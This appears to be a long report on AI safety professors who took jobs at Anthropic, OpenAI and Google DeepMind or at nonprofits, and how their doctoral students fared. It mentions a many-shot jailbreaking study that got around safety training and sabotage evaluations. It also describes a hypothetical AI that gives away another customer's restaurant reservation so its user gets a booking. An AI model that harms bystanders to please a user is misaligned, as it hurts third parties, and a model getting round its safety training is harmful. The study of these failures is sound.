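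*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) found that models' new ability to accept much longer inputs had opened a way around their safety training. Anil was the first of its 34 authors, and Grosse and Duvenaud were the last two. The effect grew in a regular mathematical pattern and appeared in the most widely used closed models, including those of other companies. Since outsiders could also use many of these models, privileged access probably mattered less here than for the influence study. But it was unusual for a doctoral student to work with dozens of colleagues on the safety of a product, and Anil's paper on prover-verifier games had only four authors.

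Duvenaud was the last author, though Anil does not name him as a supervisor. He was also the last author on *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), which came from his team at Anthropic and had Anil as one of four equal lead authors. By then Anil appears to have been getting senior guidance from whichever professor was leading the project, as an employee would. If Grosse had been busy, Anil could have turned to Duvenaud in the same company, but a student on leave at another firm could not count on finding a second professor from their university there.

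### The case for and against dual appointments

The main benefit to students is access to the company's models. In the influence study, for example, Grosse's students could work on models whose internals nobody outside the company could inspect, without giving up their degrees. After several months on a project there, a student would also have colleagues besides the advisor who could recommend them for a job.

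A dual appointment also keeps a PhD supervisor in the department. Duvenaud warned applicants that their chances were poor because so many machine-learning professors had gone to industry. He also said he mostly admits people who have already done closely related research, which he acknowledged "partly defeats the purpose of graduate school". He takes about one student a year, and at that rate the department loses roughly one place for each year a professor doesn't recruit. Grosse is still taking students, whereas Bowman had stopped by 2023.

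However, a professor with two jobs has less time for each. Nobody has published how Grosse divides his week or how often he meets students who don't work at Anthropic. He is not taking postdocs who could share the supervision, and he says on his page that he cannot answer individual applicants, but many professors with one job would say the same. He also mentors researchers on training data attribution through MATS. Students whose projects have little to do with that subject are the most likely to get too little of his time, since his work for one job would not help much with the other. Bao's 2025 preprint suggests that such projects continue, but it doesn't show how much attention they get.

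Control by the company is a more serious objection, and Duvenaud's own account partly supports it. The purpose of his team's tests came from Anthropic's safety policy. In the interview with Filan, recorded the week his sabbatical ended, he said the team had published on a fixed date, listed the tests' problems, and was still improving the tests, but "that's out of my hands now". A professor can accept this at the end of a leave, but a doctoral student who left the company partway through a project might lose a thesis chapter. Duvenaud also stopped himself mid-answer when discussing Claude's safety because he did not want to speak for Anthropic.

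The published record doesn't show Anthropic holding back these students' work. Anil was an author on several company papers within about a year of the influence study, and Bae published the next step in his research from Toronto. But a project that the company stopped or kept secret would not appear in that record. Neither Anil nor Bae appears to have written about how they chose their topics at Anthropic, or whether anyone asked them to leave something out. Training data attribution is also an easy subject to publish on, since knowing how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data gives little help to a competitor or an attacker. A student working on a new way to make models more capable might have had much less freedom to publish.

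A supervisor who works for the student's next employer also has a conflict of interest, which access does not remove. The supervisor has some reason to want the student out of the university early, or to value company results over the thesis. Anil's second supervisor, Hinton, did not work at Anthropic. Requiring a second supervisor from outside the company for every student who works at their advisor's company would be an easy protection.

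Some of the benefits don't depend on holding two jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants affect people's ability to make their own decisions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using methods meant to protect users' privacy. Duvenaud was the senior author, though he had left Anthropic more than a year earlier. The data presumably came through his co-authors. The first author, Mrinank Sharma, had worked with him on earlier Anthropic papers. A professor who returns may therefore keep some access through former colleagues, but has to rely on their goodwill, and the professor's students have to rely on it even more.

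### What Duvenaud returned to do

After returning to Toronto, Duvenaud told Filan that he had tenure and "a lot of freedom", and wanted to work on things that people had no other incentive to study. He said alignment research at Anthropic had been much smaller and more experimental when he arrived, but now had plenty of capable people. He thought the neglected question was what would happen to people once AI systems could do their jobs, even if those systems did what their owners wanted. He compared humans in that position to animals in a nature reserve, which keep their land only until someone has a strong enough reason to take it.

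His research since then has followed this plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, argues that people could lose influence over their economies and governments step by step, without any AI system seizing power. He has organised three workshops on society after such systems arrive and written newspaper articles on the subject. He also advises several AI safety organisations.

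His change of subject may have mattered as much to his existing students as his return. In his November 2023 note, he warned applicants that he would spend little time in the near future on probabilistic models and the other mathematical topics he was known for, except where they helped with his new questions. Students who had come for those topics may not have had his full attention even after he returned in October 2024. His homepage lists some of this work as coming out during his leave, including a 2024 paper with Choi on making numerical predictions with language models. It isn't clear how he supervised any students whose projects no longer fitted his plans after that.

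Toronto did gain a senior person willing to build things there. Duvenaud has co-chaired the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Toronto centre for research on technology and society, since 2024, when it gave him a chair worth C$500,000. In 2026 he also received a C$750,000 renewal of his CIFAR chair. In October 2025 he gave a lecture, *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals*, in the computer science department's distinguished series. He had led work on such evals at Anthropic, so students who had never worked there could hear about it from him.

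Duvenaud's return gave Toronto back a professor interested in AI safety, but he had moved away from technical alignment, so Grosse was the more obvious advisor for a student who wanted to work on that. Duvenaud also recommends Tim Rudner to applicants, saying he is due to start as a professor at Toronto in autumn 2026 and will probably take many students. *Tim G. J. Rudner* lists AI safety and AI governance among Rudner's interests. If he recruits as Duvenaud expects, his arrival could add more doctoral places in a few years than Duvenaud's return did.

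## Aleksander Mądry's lab at MIT after he joined OpenAI

Aleksander Mądry, a computer science professor at MIT, went on leave in 2023 to work at OpenAI and was still on leave in October 2026, whereas Duvenaud returned to his university within a year and a half. At least two doctoral students finished during Mądry's leave with him as their only listed advisor, and a third student of his is now a professor. Saachi Jain, who appears to have been in the lab too, became OpenAI's interim head of safety systems in July 2026. She is the most likely to have followed Mądry to OpenAI, but the dates of her doctorate and of her arrival there are not yet confirmed.

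### Out of OpenAI and back again

According to his MIT page, Mądry finished his PhD at MIT in 2011 and was on the faculty of EPFL in Switzerland until early 2015, when he returned to MIT. The last course on the page is from spring 2023. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he looked back on almost three years at OpenAI when he left in May 2026, so he must have started around mid-2023. The roster at his departure for OpenAI therefore consists of the people he was supervising that summer.

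At OpenAI, Mądry first led Preparedness, a new team that assessed the company's most advanced models for catastrophic risks, including cyber and biological threats and models acting with more autonomy. In July 2024, OpenAI took him off the team and moved him to research on AI reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* first reported the move, and people familiar with the decision confirmed it to CNBC (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, 2024). OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. Other researchers left Preparedness soon afterwards, according to Mint's *Things to move fast* (2026), and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

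La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) gives Mądry's statements about leaving OpenAI and returning. In May 2026 he wrote that AI would have one of its greatest effects on how companies understand, decide and operate, and that he wanted to build what should come next. On 19 October he announced that what he had thought was leaving OpenAI "became more of a sabbatical". He said he would now work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who had asked him to come back. Infobae found no job title in either man's posts.

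Mądry doesn't seem to have returned to MIT in the five months after he left OpenAI. In October, Infobae still described him as on leave from his professorship. His MIT page is weaker evidence because it still listed him at OpenAI in August 2026, three months after he left. The page also invites people who want to work with him to apply to the PhD programme and mention his name, but it is too out of date to show that he is recruiting.

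Mądry has now been on leave for more than three years, which is over a year longer than MIT normally allows and more than half the median time to complete a computer science doctorate in the US. A student who joined the lab in autumn 2022 would have had him on campus for one academic year.

### Why the lab is a borderline case

Mądry counts as an alignment advisor mainly because of the job he took at OpenAI. MIT News described his research as making machine learning more accurate, efficient and robust against errors, and quoted him on training models that people can use "safely, reliably, and in a way that they understand". Many alignment researchers would accept that goal, but he was talking about machine learning in general.

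Mądry did use the word "alignment", but in a narrower sense. He argued in *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment* that image models depart from human perception in unexpected ways. In his example, a model classifies a photograph as a pig with 91% confidence. After someone adds a pattern scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, the model classifies the photograph as an airplane with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example.

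*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which Mądry wrote with Dimitris Tsipras and three others, turned this weakness into a way of training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average error small. The paper proposed making the average *worst-case* error small:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, L measures the model's error, and E is the average over the training data. The change δ belongs to Δ, the set of alterations small enough to leave the picture looking the same. Training alternates between searching for the alteration to each image that most increases the model's error and adjusting θ so that the model labels the altered image correctly.

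Robustness research was reasonable preparation for a post like the one at Preparedness. Someone testing whether a model is dangerous has to assume that people will try to get around its protections, and robustness researchers had learned how easily a weak test can mislead them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry broke 13 published defences that had passed their inventors' own tests, designing an attack for each one.

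The lab's other large subject, data attribution, is even closer to alignment as other groups practise it, since Grosse works on it at Anthropic. In *Datamodels* (2022), the MIT group took a different route from the influence functions that Grosse, Bae and Anil used. Its researchers trained many copies of a model, each on a different random part of the data, and recorded what every copy did with one test example. They then fitted a simple formula to the results:

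*f*(*S*) ≈ *w*₀ + the sum of *w*ᵢ over every training example *i* in *S*.

*S* is the part of the data a given copy was trained on, and *f*(*S*) is that copy's output on the test example. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much the output changes when the training data includes example *i*. The method needs a great many training runs, so it suits small models, but a university can use it without a company's help.

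Similar research could therefore be called alignment in Toronto and reliable machine learning at MIT, so leaving the lab out because of the name would be arbitrary. However, a student who joined it to study image classifiers had not necessarily chosen a career in AI safety. If that student went to OpenAI to make models better at reasoning, academic alignment research would not have lost anyone. The lab is better evidence of how students finish their doctorates under an absent advisor than of how many people alignment research lost.

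### The students in the lab

Theses, university pages and one student's own site place five doctoral students in the lab.

| PhD student | Advisors | Finished | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sung Min Park | Aleksander Mądry | September 2024 | Unknown |
| Alaa Khaddaj | Aleksander Mądry | 2025 | Unknown |
| Andrew Ilyas | Aleksander Mądry and probably Constantinos Daskalakis | By autumn 2024 | Stein Fellow at Stanford, then professor at Carnegie Mellon |
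| Logan Engstrom | Aleksander Mądry | Not yet, on a page that lists a 2025 paper | None yet |
| Aspen Hopkins | In Mądry's lab, advisor not named | Unknown | Unknown |

Park and Ilyas were in the lab when Mądry left, since both finished about a year later. Khaddaj and Engstrom almost certainly were too, since very few people complete a doctorate in two years. Hopkins's presence is less certain without a start date. The table lists no postdocs, though a lab of this size may well have had some.

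Jain, Hadi Salman, Kristian Georgiev, Joshua Vendrow, Benjamin Cohen-Wang and Harshay Shah may also belong on the list. Their theses would show who supervised them and when they finished. Salman wrote papers with Mądry in 2020 and 2021, but those papers don't establish either fact.

Hopkins's status is uncertain because it rests on the directory of CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, which is unreliable about who is still a student. MIT CSAIL's *Aspen Hopkins*, dated 9 December 2025, describes Hopkins as a PhD student in the lab and in the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. MIT CSAIL's *Logan Engstrom* is dated 4 December 2025. MIT CSAIL's *Andrew Ilyas* has the same date as Engstrom's entry but still calls Ilyas a graduate student, more than a year after he moved to Stanford, and is almost identical to a copy last updated in February 2020. CSAIL probably moved its entries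 to a new website in December 2025, and the software gave each one a new date. Hopkins and Engstrom may well have been enrolled that month, but the directory can't establish it.

On a personal page, Engstrom reports being a final-year PhD student advised by Mądry and funded by a Google fellowship. The page is undated but lists a 2025 paper, so Engstrom spent at least the last year and a half of the doctorate, and probably more, with an advisor at OpenAI. The fellowship would have made Engstrom less dependent on Mądry's grants.

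None of these records includes the start date of a doctorate, so time to degree is unknown for all five. Only Ilyas has even a rough minimum, at least four and a half years, because he was a graduate student by February 2020 and had finished by autumn 2024. Depending on when he began, his total could be shorter than the median or well above it.

### Finishing a thesis with an advisor at OpenAI

Park's thesis, *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data* (2024), and Khaddaj's, *How Data Drives ML Models Performance* (2025), both name Mądry as the only advisor. Mądry presumably approved both theses, as MIT requires, while he was working at OpenAI. There is no sign that anyone took over as advisor to Park or Khaddaj, whereas at NYU, He He seems to have replaced Bowman as Jacob Pfau's formal advisor.

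That spared both students from having to persuade a new professor to take on a half-finished project. But the library catalogue entries don't show how much advising they received. An entry would look the same whether a professor had met with the student weekly for years or only read a few late drafts. The entries also leave out the other members of the thesis committee, who may have done some of the supervision that Mądry no longer had time for.

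Park was also well placed to manage with less help. Park's thesis begins with datamodels, and Park had shared first authorship of the 2022 paper on them with two others, about a year before Mądry left. Park therefore already had a topic, a method and first results, which a first-year student in the lab would still have been looking for. Khaddaj's thesis, on how data affects a model's performance, also covers an established subject of the lab. Neither student seems to have changed direction to suit Mądry's new job.

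The students could also help each other. *Datamodels* had three equal first authors, Park, Ilyas and Engstrom, so each had two colleagues in the lab who knew the project as well as anyone. But this help doesn't last, because the most experienced students graduate first. Ilyas and Park had finished by autumn 2024, and Engstrom was still there.

Engstrom and Ilyas kept working together all the same. Along with Benjamin Chen, they were equal first authors of *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), and Mądry was last. The paper takes data attribution a step further. Let *z* stand for the choices a developer makes before training, such as how much weight to give each training example. *A*(*z*) is the model that results, and φ is a score for how good that model is. The metagradient is

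∇φ(*A*(*z*)), taken with respect to *z*.

It shows how a slight change in each choice would affect the final score. A developer can adjust the choices in the direction that improves the score, train the model again, and repeat. Two years into his leave, Mądry was still publishing with a student on the lab's own subject. Being last author doesn't establish how much he contributed, but it suggests that he had not handed the research over to someone else.

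Ilyas has the best-documented career of the five. He joined Stanford's statistics department as a fellow in autumn 2024, according to the department's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*, and later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He may have been better protected from Mądry's move than Park or Khaddaj by having a second advisor. Wikipedia's unreviewed *Draft:Andrew Ilyas* lists Daskalakis, another MIT professor, in that role, but Ilyas's thesis would be a much better source.

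In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas*, Ilyas explains his interest in the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that people struggle to anticipate how models will fail until it is too late, and that AI systems must become more predictable to benefit humanity in the long run. He had worked on the same papers as Park and Engstrom, and he chose an academic career while his advisor was at OpenAI.

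Hopkins, if still enrolled, may have had the least support. The directory lists Hopkins in both the lab and the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. Mądry ran both, and CNBC reported in 2024 that he was on leave from the center too. Another member of the center may have stepped in, but it is unknown who supervised Hopkins day to day. Since Mądry has gone back to OpenAI, students still in the lab can't count on having him on campus before they finish.

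### Saachi Jain at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice-president, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) cited a *Wired* report that Jain would be interim head of safety systems. Jain would hold the post while OpenAI looked for a permanent head, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

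If Jain was Mądry's student, she is the clearest example of someone from the lab taking up the work he had gone to OpenAI to do. She took charge around the time, in September, that the company gave its Astra model the highest rating for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

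Scandinaro had become head of Preparedness five months before Jain's appointment, so Jain did not simply inherit Mądry's old job. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI said that it still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Mądry could not have given her the post either. He had stopped running Preparedness two years earlier and had left the company in May. Jain stayed and was promoted two months later, so whatever first took her to OpenAI, her career there no longer depended on him. He returned to the company in October but announced no title, so it is unclear how his work with Pachocki relates to that of the head of safety systems.

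Jain followed Mądry to OpenAI if she was his student in summer 2023 and joined after he did, but not if she was already there when he arrived. The same test applies to Salman and Georgiev, who are also reportedly at OpenAI. Their start dates and the kind of work they were hired to do are unconfirmed.

Anyone who did follow Mądry to work on safety had him as head of Preparedness for about a year at most. In May 2024, two months before his reassignment, OpenAI also disbanded a separate team that worked on the long-term risks of AI, after both of its leaders resigned. A doctoral student normally keeps the same advisor for several years, but an employee who joins a company to work with a particular person may have a different manager within months.

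### Following and regrouping

Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, former lab members who reportedly work or have worked at OpenAI, probably graduated before Mądry's leave began and so didn't lose their advisor. Tsipras was publishing with him by 2017 and Santurkar by 2018, and a doctorate already under way then would normally have ended by about 2023. Their joint papers with him on his MIT page end in 2021, but so does the whole list, which he labels as older work, so it can't be used to date their graduation.

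If they had already graduated, they were colleagues who came together again at the same company, so nobody had to take over their supervision and Mądry's departure could not have delayed their degrees. Their moves may still reflect the lab's network. Referrals can go in either direction, and a graduate who joined OpenAI before Mądry might have made the company more attractive to him.

Including students who graduated before Mądry joined OpenAI would overstate how many followed him there. Someone searching OpenAI's staff for people from the lab could find Jain, Salman, Georgiev, Tsipras and Santurkar, and count five followers. If Tsipras and Santurkar graduated before summer 2023, at most three of the five followed him, and none of those three is confirmed. Park's and Khaddaj's next jobs are unknown, so either of them could also be a follower.

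If Jain, Salman and Georgiev all followed Mądry and none of the five students in the table did, that would be three out of eight. If each had independently had a 10% chance of following him, three or more would do so only about 4% of the time. Adding Vendrow, Cohen-Wang and Shah, also assumed not to have followed, raises that probability to about 9%. If each of the eleven had a 20% chance instead, it would be 38%, so three followers would not be surprising.

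The higher figure may be closer to the truth for this lab, since two earlier graduates, Tsipras and Santurkar, reportedly went to OpenAI as well. If they joined before Mądry, their moves would suggest that the lab's graduates often went there without his help. If they joined after him, he may have influenced their decisions too, so their moves couldn't provide a base rate.

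## Anca Dragan's students at Berkeley after she joined Google DeepMind

Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at UC Berkeley, went on leave around the end of 2023 to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Three of her four known students had a second advisor at Berkeley, unlike Park and Khaddaj at MIT. One of the three, Jessy Lin, has since finished in about the usual time. None of the four has a known next job, so it is unclear whether any followed Dragan there.

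### A leave spent close to campus

In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk dated 9 December 2023, Dragan (2023) announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley after eight years as a professor there. She said that AI systems were becoming more capable and that it was time for her to "contribute alignment work in industry as well". In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) said in October 2024 that she had been in her new job for almost a year, so she started at about the time of the announcement. The roster at her departure is therefore the people she was supervising that winter.

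A second reason, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), is that she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs. The article doesn't cite a statement by her, and she did not mention resources in the 2023 talk. But the reason fits her comments there that she had made little progress on modelling human behaviour and hoped large AI models' understanding of people would help.

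Accounts differ on how much time Dragan kept for Berkeley. TechCrunch reported in February 2024 that she would split her time between DeepMind and Berkeley, which sounds more like a dual appointment than a full leave. Before ChatGPT, AI companies often let established professors keep their university posts part-time, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), though professors disagree about whether this has become rarer.

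In a 2025 biography, Dragan wrote that she was on leave from Berkeley but also that she runs the InterACT Lab, her research group there. In July 2026 the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI still listed her jobs at both Berkeley and Google DeepMind on its page *Anca Dragan*. If she is still on leave, she has been away for nearly three years, so the university must have renewed the leave more than once.

In the 2023 talk, Dragan said she would work in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Google DeepMind was building up its alignment group, and invited people there to get in touch about joining her. Her students could still meet her in person, and could have taken a job on her team without moving to another city. They were also used to her having a second job, since she had spent one day a week at the self-driving car company Waymo for six years.

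### What the lab studied

The InterACT Lab studies how machines can work with people, which includes learning what people want. In *What to optimize for*, a conference keynote from July 2025, Dragan described the choice of what to optimise as a deeper and harder question than how to optimise it. A system trained towards the wrong target can look successful. In one of her examples, someone asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant, and the system replaces another customer's reservation. The person sees a booking and approves, so the system learns to do it again.

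The lab treats a person's real goal as a hidden reward function, *r*, and the person's words and actions as evidence about it. To use that evidence, a machine needs a model of how people choose. The standard model assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. It gives the chance of choosing A over B as

exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

Under one model of human choice, a person picks A over B about 73% of the time if A is worth one unit more to them. Dragan said in 2023 that this model is wrong, and that even a small error in it can lead to a catastrophically wrong estimate of what people want. Her group had found assumptions under which a better model guarantees a better estimate, although real behaviour probably satisfies those assumptions only approximately.

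Around 2015 Dragan's lab was already learning reward functions by asking people which of two options they preferred. Companies now use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models. Her later students therefore had skills that frontier companies wanted, whether or not she worked at one.

### The students in the lab

Dragan said in the 2023 talk, without naming them, that some of her students were still in the lab. Four doctoral students were probably there at the time.

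| PhD student | Advisors | Started | Finished | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessy Lin | Daniel Klein and Anca Dragan | Fall 2020 | By June 2026 | Unknown |
| Micah Carroll | Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell | Fall 2020 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Probably Anca Dragan | Fall 2020 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Joey Hong | Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine | Unknown | Not by February 2026 | None yet |

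Lin has the clearest record. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of Berkeley theses from June 2026, includes her *Collaborative Language Agents* and names both advisors. *Our People*, the staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley alignment center where Dragan is a lead researcher, lists fall 2020 as the start of Lin's PhD. Her PhD therefore took at most about 5.8 years, close to the US median of 5.7.

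Carroll calls himself a fifth-year student on his website. He also started in fall 2020, so he must have written that in the 2024–25 academic year, and it doesn't show where he is now. The center still lists Carroll and Laidlaw as current students, but it does the same for Lin and for Hanlin Zhu, whose thesis is also on the 2026 list.

Neither Carroll nor Laidlaw is on that list. They may have graduated in 2025, they may not have graduated yet, or the list may be incomplete. The list also omits Niklas Lauffer, who appears among the year's graduates in a showcase from BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research lab. Lin is missing from the showcase. So a student's absence from either source is poor evidence that they haven't graduated.

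Laidlaw's place on the roster is provisional because the center does not name his advisor. Dragan's page on dblp, a publication index, lists a 2025 paper with Laidlaw as first author and Dragan as last, which suggests that she advised him. Hong names both advisors but gives no start date, and was probably in the lab before Dragan left. The dblp page also lists a 2025 paper by Jerry Zhi-Yang He, Sashrika Pandey, Mariah Schrum and Dragan, but it doesn't show whether she supervised any of the other three.

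Lawrence Chan, whose doctorate Dragan and Russell advised, is harder to classify because the center lists him as an alumnus with the year 2023 but also describes him as still pursuing the PhD. He had been working since January 2023 at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. If he was still enrolled when Dragan joined DeepMind, he was one of her students at the time, but he had started at METR almost a year earlier.

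### Whether a second advisor helped

Students in the lab had shared advisors since its early years, so co-advising did not begin as a response to Dragan's leave. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who now runs an alignment group at MIT, was advised at Berkeley by Dragan, Russell and Pieter Abbeel. Dragan counts him, Dorsa Sadigh, Jaime Fisac and Rohin Shah among her students. All four began their PhDs between 2012 and 2014, and she arrived in about 2015, so each presumably had another advisor first. Carroll had published with both Dragan and Russell by 2022.

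The arrangement should have made her leave easier on the students. Russell, Klein and Levine already knew them and could serve as the permanent advisor that Berkeley requires. A second professor may also have grant money. Carroll and Laidlaw depended less on grants because Carroll had won a fellowship from the National Science Foundation and Laidlaw had won one from a national defense programme.

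Lin finished in under six years, well within the range for students who graduated while Dragan was working at Berkeley. Going by calendar years, Sadigh and Fisac took five years, Shah took six and Hadfield-Menell took seven. Dragan kept publishing with her students after she joined Google DeepMind. Carroll's 2024 paper on AI systems that change what people want has Russell and Dragan as its last two authors, and in 2025 she published with Hong and Laidlaw as well as with Carroll.

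But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to co-advising. None of the four is known to have had Dragan as sole advisor, so there is nobody in her lab to compare them with. And Park and Khaddaj finished without a second advisor.

Lin, Carroll and Laidlaw, like Park, were in their fourth year when Dragan left, so they probably needed less help than a first-year student would have. There is no record of a first-year student in the lab that winter.

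The thesis list may also overstate Dragan's role. It lists Klein and Rediet Abebe as advisors to Eve Fleisig, another 2026 graduate, while BAIR lists only Klein. Abebe had left Berkeley for a professorship in Tübingen, so an absent professor can still be listed as an advisor when a colleague on campus may be doing most of the supervision. The same could be true of Lin, whose advisors were Klein and Dragan.

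Hong's newest listed paper, from 2025, has Levine as last author and does not include Dragan. Levine may have taken over more of the advising, but students with two advisors often do projects with only one. Publications do not show how often Dragan met with any of the four students.

### Who went to Google DeepMind

Lin, Carroll and Laidlaw's next posts are unknown. Any of them could have followed Dragan to Google DeepMind, joined a rival such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or stayed in academia. Hong was still a student in February 2026. Chan is the only person connected to the roster who is known to have gone to a nonprofit.

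Shah finished his doctorate in 2020 and went to work on AI safety at DeepMind, apparently well before Dragan joined. Their connection may have helped bring her there, although she has not said so. By October 2024, she said, he was running the company's work on the safety of more advanced future systems, one of the areas she oversaw.

Other people from the Center for Human-Compatible AI have also gone to Google DeepMind but do not belong on a list of Dragan's students. Russell advised Scott Emmons, and he and Sanjit Seshia jointly advised Lauffer. Alex Turner was a research fellow at the center, not a doctoral student. Michael Dennis finished his PhD in 2023, and the center does not name his advisor.

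Russell's students are a useful comparison because he stayed at Berkeley. The center and the showcase together list six former doctoral students he advised without Dragan. Four of them joined frontier companies, Emmons and Lauffer at Google DeepMind and Zhu and Sam Toyer at OpenAI. Daniel Filan went to MATS, and Thanard Kurutach went to the self-driving car company Cruise.

These six are not a complete list of his students, and the wider lab looks quite different. Of the 37 graduates in the 2026 showcase, 23 listed their next step. One was going to Google DeepMind, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. None of the 37 listed Dragan as an advisor.

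The chance that at least one of Lin, Carroll and Laidlaw would join Google DeepMind depends heavily on the comparison group. If they decided independently, and each was as likely to join as the 23 graduates with plans (one in 23), the chance is about 12%. At the rate among Russell's six students (two in six), it is about 70%. The higher figure is probably nearer the truth, because Russell's students worked on subjects closer to theirs.

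If most of the students joined OpenAI or Anthropic, that would count against the idea that they followed Dragan to DeepMind. It would suggest that companies were competing for people with their skills, as Toyer's and Zhu's moves to OpenAI already suggest. Dragan's departure could still have influenced students who joined a rival, because an advisor who leaves for industry makes staying at the university less attractive and can introduce students to people at several companies. Counting only the students who joined DeepMind would miss both effects.

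### The students who finished before she left

According to Dragan's biography, some of her former students have become professors at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. Sadigh went to Stanford, Hadfield-Menell to MIT, and Fisac to Princeton after working as a research scientist at Waymo. The biography also lists former students at DeepMind, Waymo and Meta, so not all of the earlier group stayed in academia. It gives no totals, and a professor's biography naturally features the most successful students, so we can't use it to work out what share became academics.

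If fewer of the later students become professors, it would not be clear that her absence was the reason. No company was selling a chatbot trained with RLHF when Sadigh and Fisac graduated, in 2017 and 2018, but by the time Lin finished, the lab's main subject was central to how companies built their products.

*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a working paper that tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, found that industry increasingly attracts younger people in the field. Among the most productive 1% of publishing scientists, those in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Few new graduates are in that group, but the gap affects what they can expect to earn in each career.

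People who left the lab shortly before Dragan did are a fairer comparison for Lin, Carroll and Laidlaw than students who graduated in 2017 or 2018, because they faced nearly the same job market as Lin. Andreea Bobu finished her PhD under Dragan in 2023 and became an assistant professor at MIT. Erdem Biyik, a postdoc with Russell and Dragan until 2023, became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. Both were looking for jobs around the time ChatGPT was released, so academic posts were still within reach for people from the lab, though two people are too few to estimate a rate.

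## Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, who left their students' universities but not for a frontier company

Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger also took on work that left them less time for their doctoral students, but neither joined a frontier company. Steinhardt co-founded a nonprofit lab in 2024 and kept his professorship at Berkeley. Krueger worked for the British government in 2023 and moved from Cambridge to Montréal in 2024, so of the two, only he left his students' university.

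Steinhardt's and Krueger's students are a useful comparison for those of Bowman, Mądry and Dragan, who joined frontier companies themselves. If both groups of students joined such companies about equally often, the advisors' moves would explain little about where the students went. At least three of Steinhardt's students have worked at a frontier company. The later careers of Krueger's students are unconfirmed.

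### Separating absence from the new employer

Steinhardt's and Krueger's students also lost some of their advisor's time, but unlike students whose advisor joins a frontier company, they did not gain a contact at one.

Let *p*(stay) be the share of students who join a frontier company when their advisor stays put, *p*(elsewhere) the share when the advisor takes up other work, and *p*(company) the share when the advisor joins a frontier company. Then

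*p*(company) − *p*(stay) = [*p*(elsewhere) − *p*(stay)] + [*p*(company) − *p*(elsewhere)].

The difference between *p*(elsewhere) and *p*(stay) is the effect of having a busier advisor. The difference between *p*(company) and *p*(elsewhere) is the further effect of the advisor's new employer, which a count of followers is meant to measure.

The comparison only works if the groups are otherwise alike, with similar topics, graduation years and appeal to employers. Steinhardt had been a research scientist at OpenAI, and Krueger was an intern on DeepMind's AI safety team in 2018, so either could probably have introduced a student to someone there. The comparison can therefore show the effect of having an advisor who works at a company now, but not the effect of having one who knows people there.

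### Steinhardt's two jobs

Steinhardt's nonprofit, Transluce, builds open-source tools for analysing AI systems. It launched in October 2024 with him as chief executive, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, which also lists him as an associate professor at Berkeley. According to Lessie AI, a professional profile site, he started the organisation in July 2024. Both dates could be right, since founders usually work on an organisation for months before announcing it. The October date has the better source, so it is the better one to use for the roster.

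Whether Steinhardt took formal leave is unconfirmed, but he seems to have combined the two jobs, much as Grosse does in Toronto. In December 2025, LawZero, another AI safety nonprofit, described him in *Jacob Steinhardt* as running a research group at Berkeley alongside Transluce. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* still listed both posts in July 2026, 21 months after Transluce's launch. A chief executive of a new organisation almost certainly has less time for students than a full-time professor, but there is no evidence of how much less.

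Steinhardt kept publishing with his doctoral students. His page on ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists a 2025 paper with Erik Jones and a 2026 paper with Alexander Pan. Dragan, who had joined Google DeepMind more than a year earlier, was a co-author of the 2025 paper. Students in Steinhardt's group could therefore know a senior person at a frontier company even though their advisor did not work at one.

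### The Berkeley students

Pan has the clearest record. In March 2026, he wrote on his website that he was working on safety at xAI, which trains the Grok models, while finishing his PhD under Steinhardt. *Ph.D. Dissertations* lists his thesis under June 2026, with Steinhardt as the only advisor. He was almost certainly on the roster in October 2024, less than two years before he finished. We don't know when he started, so we can't tell whether he finished late.

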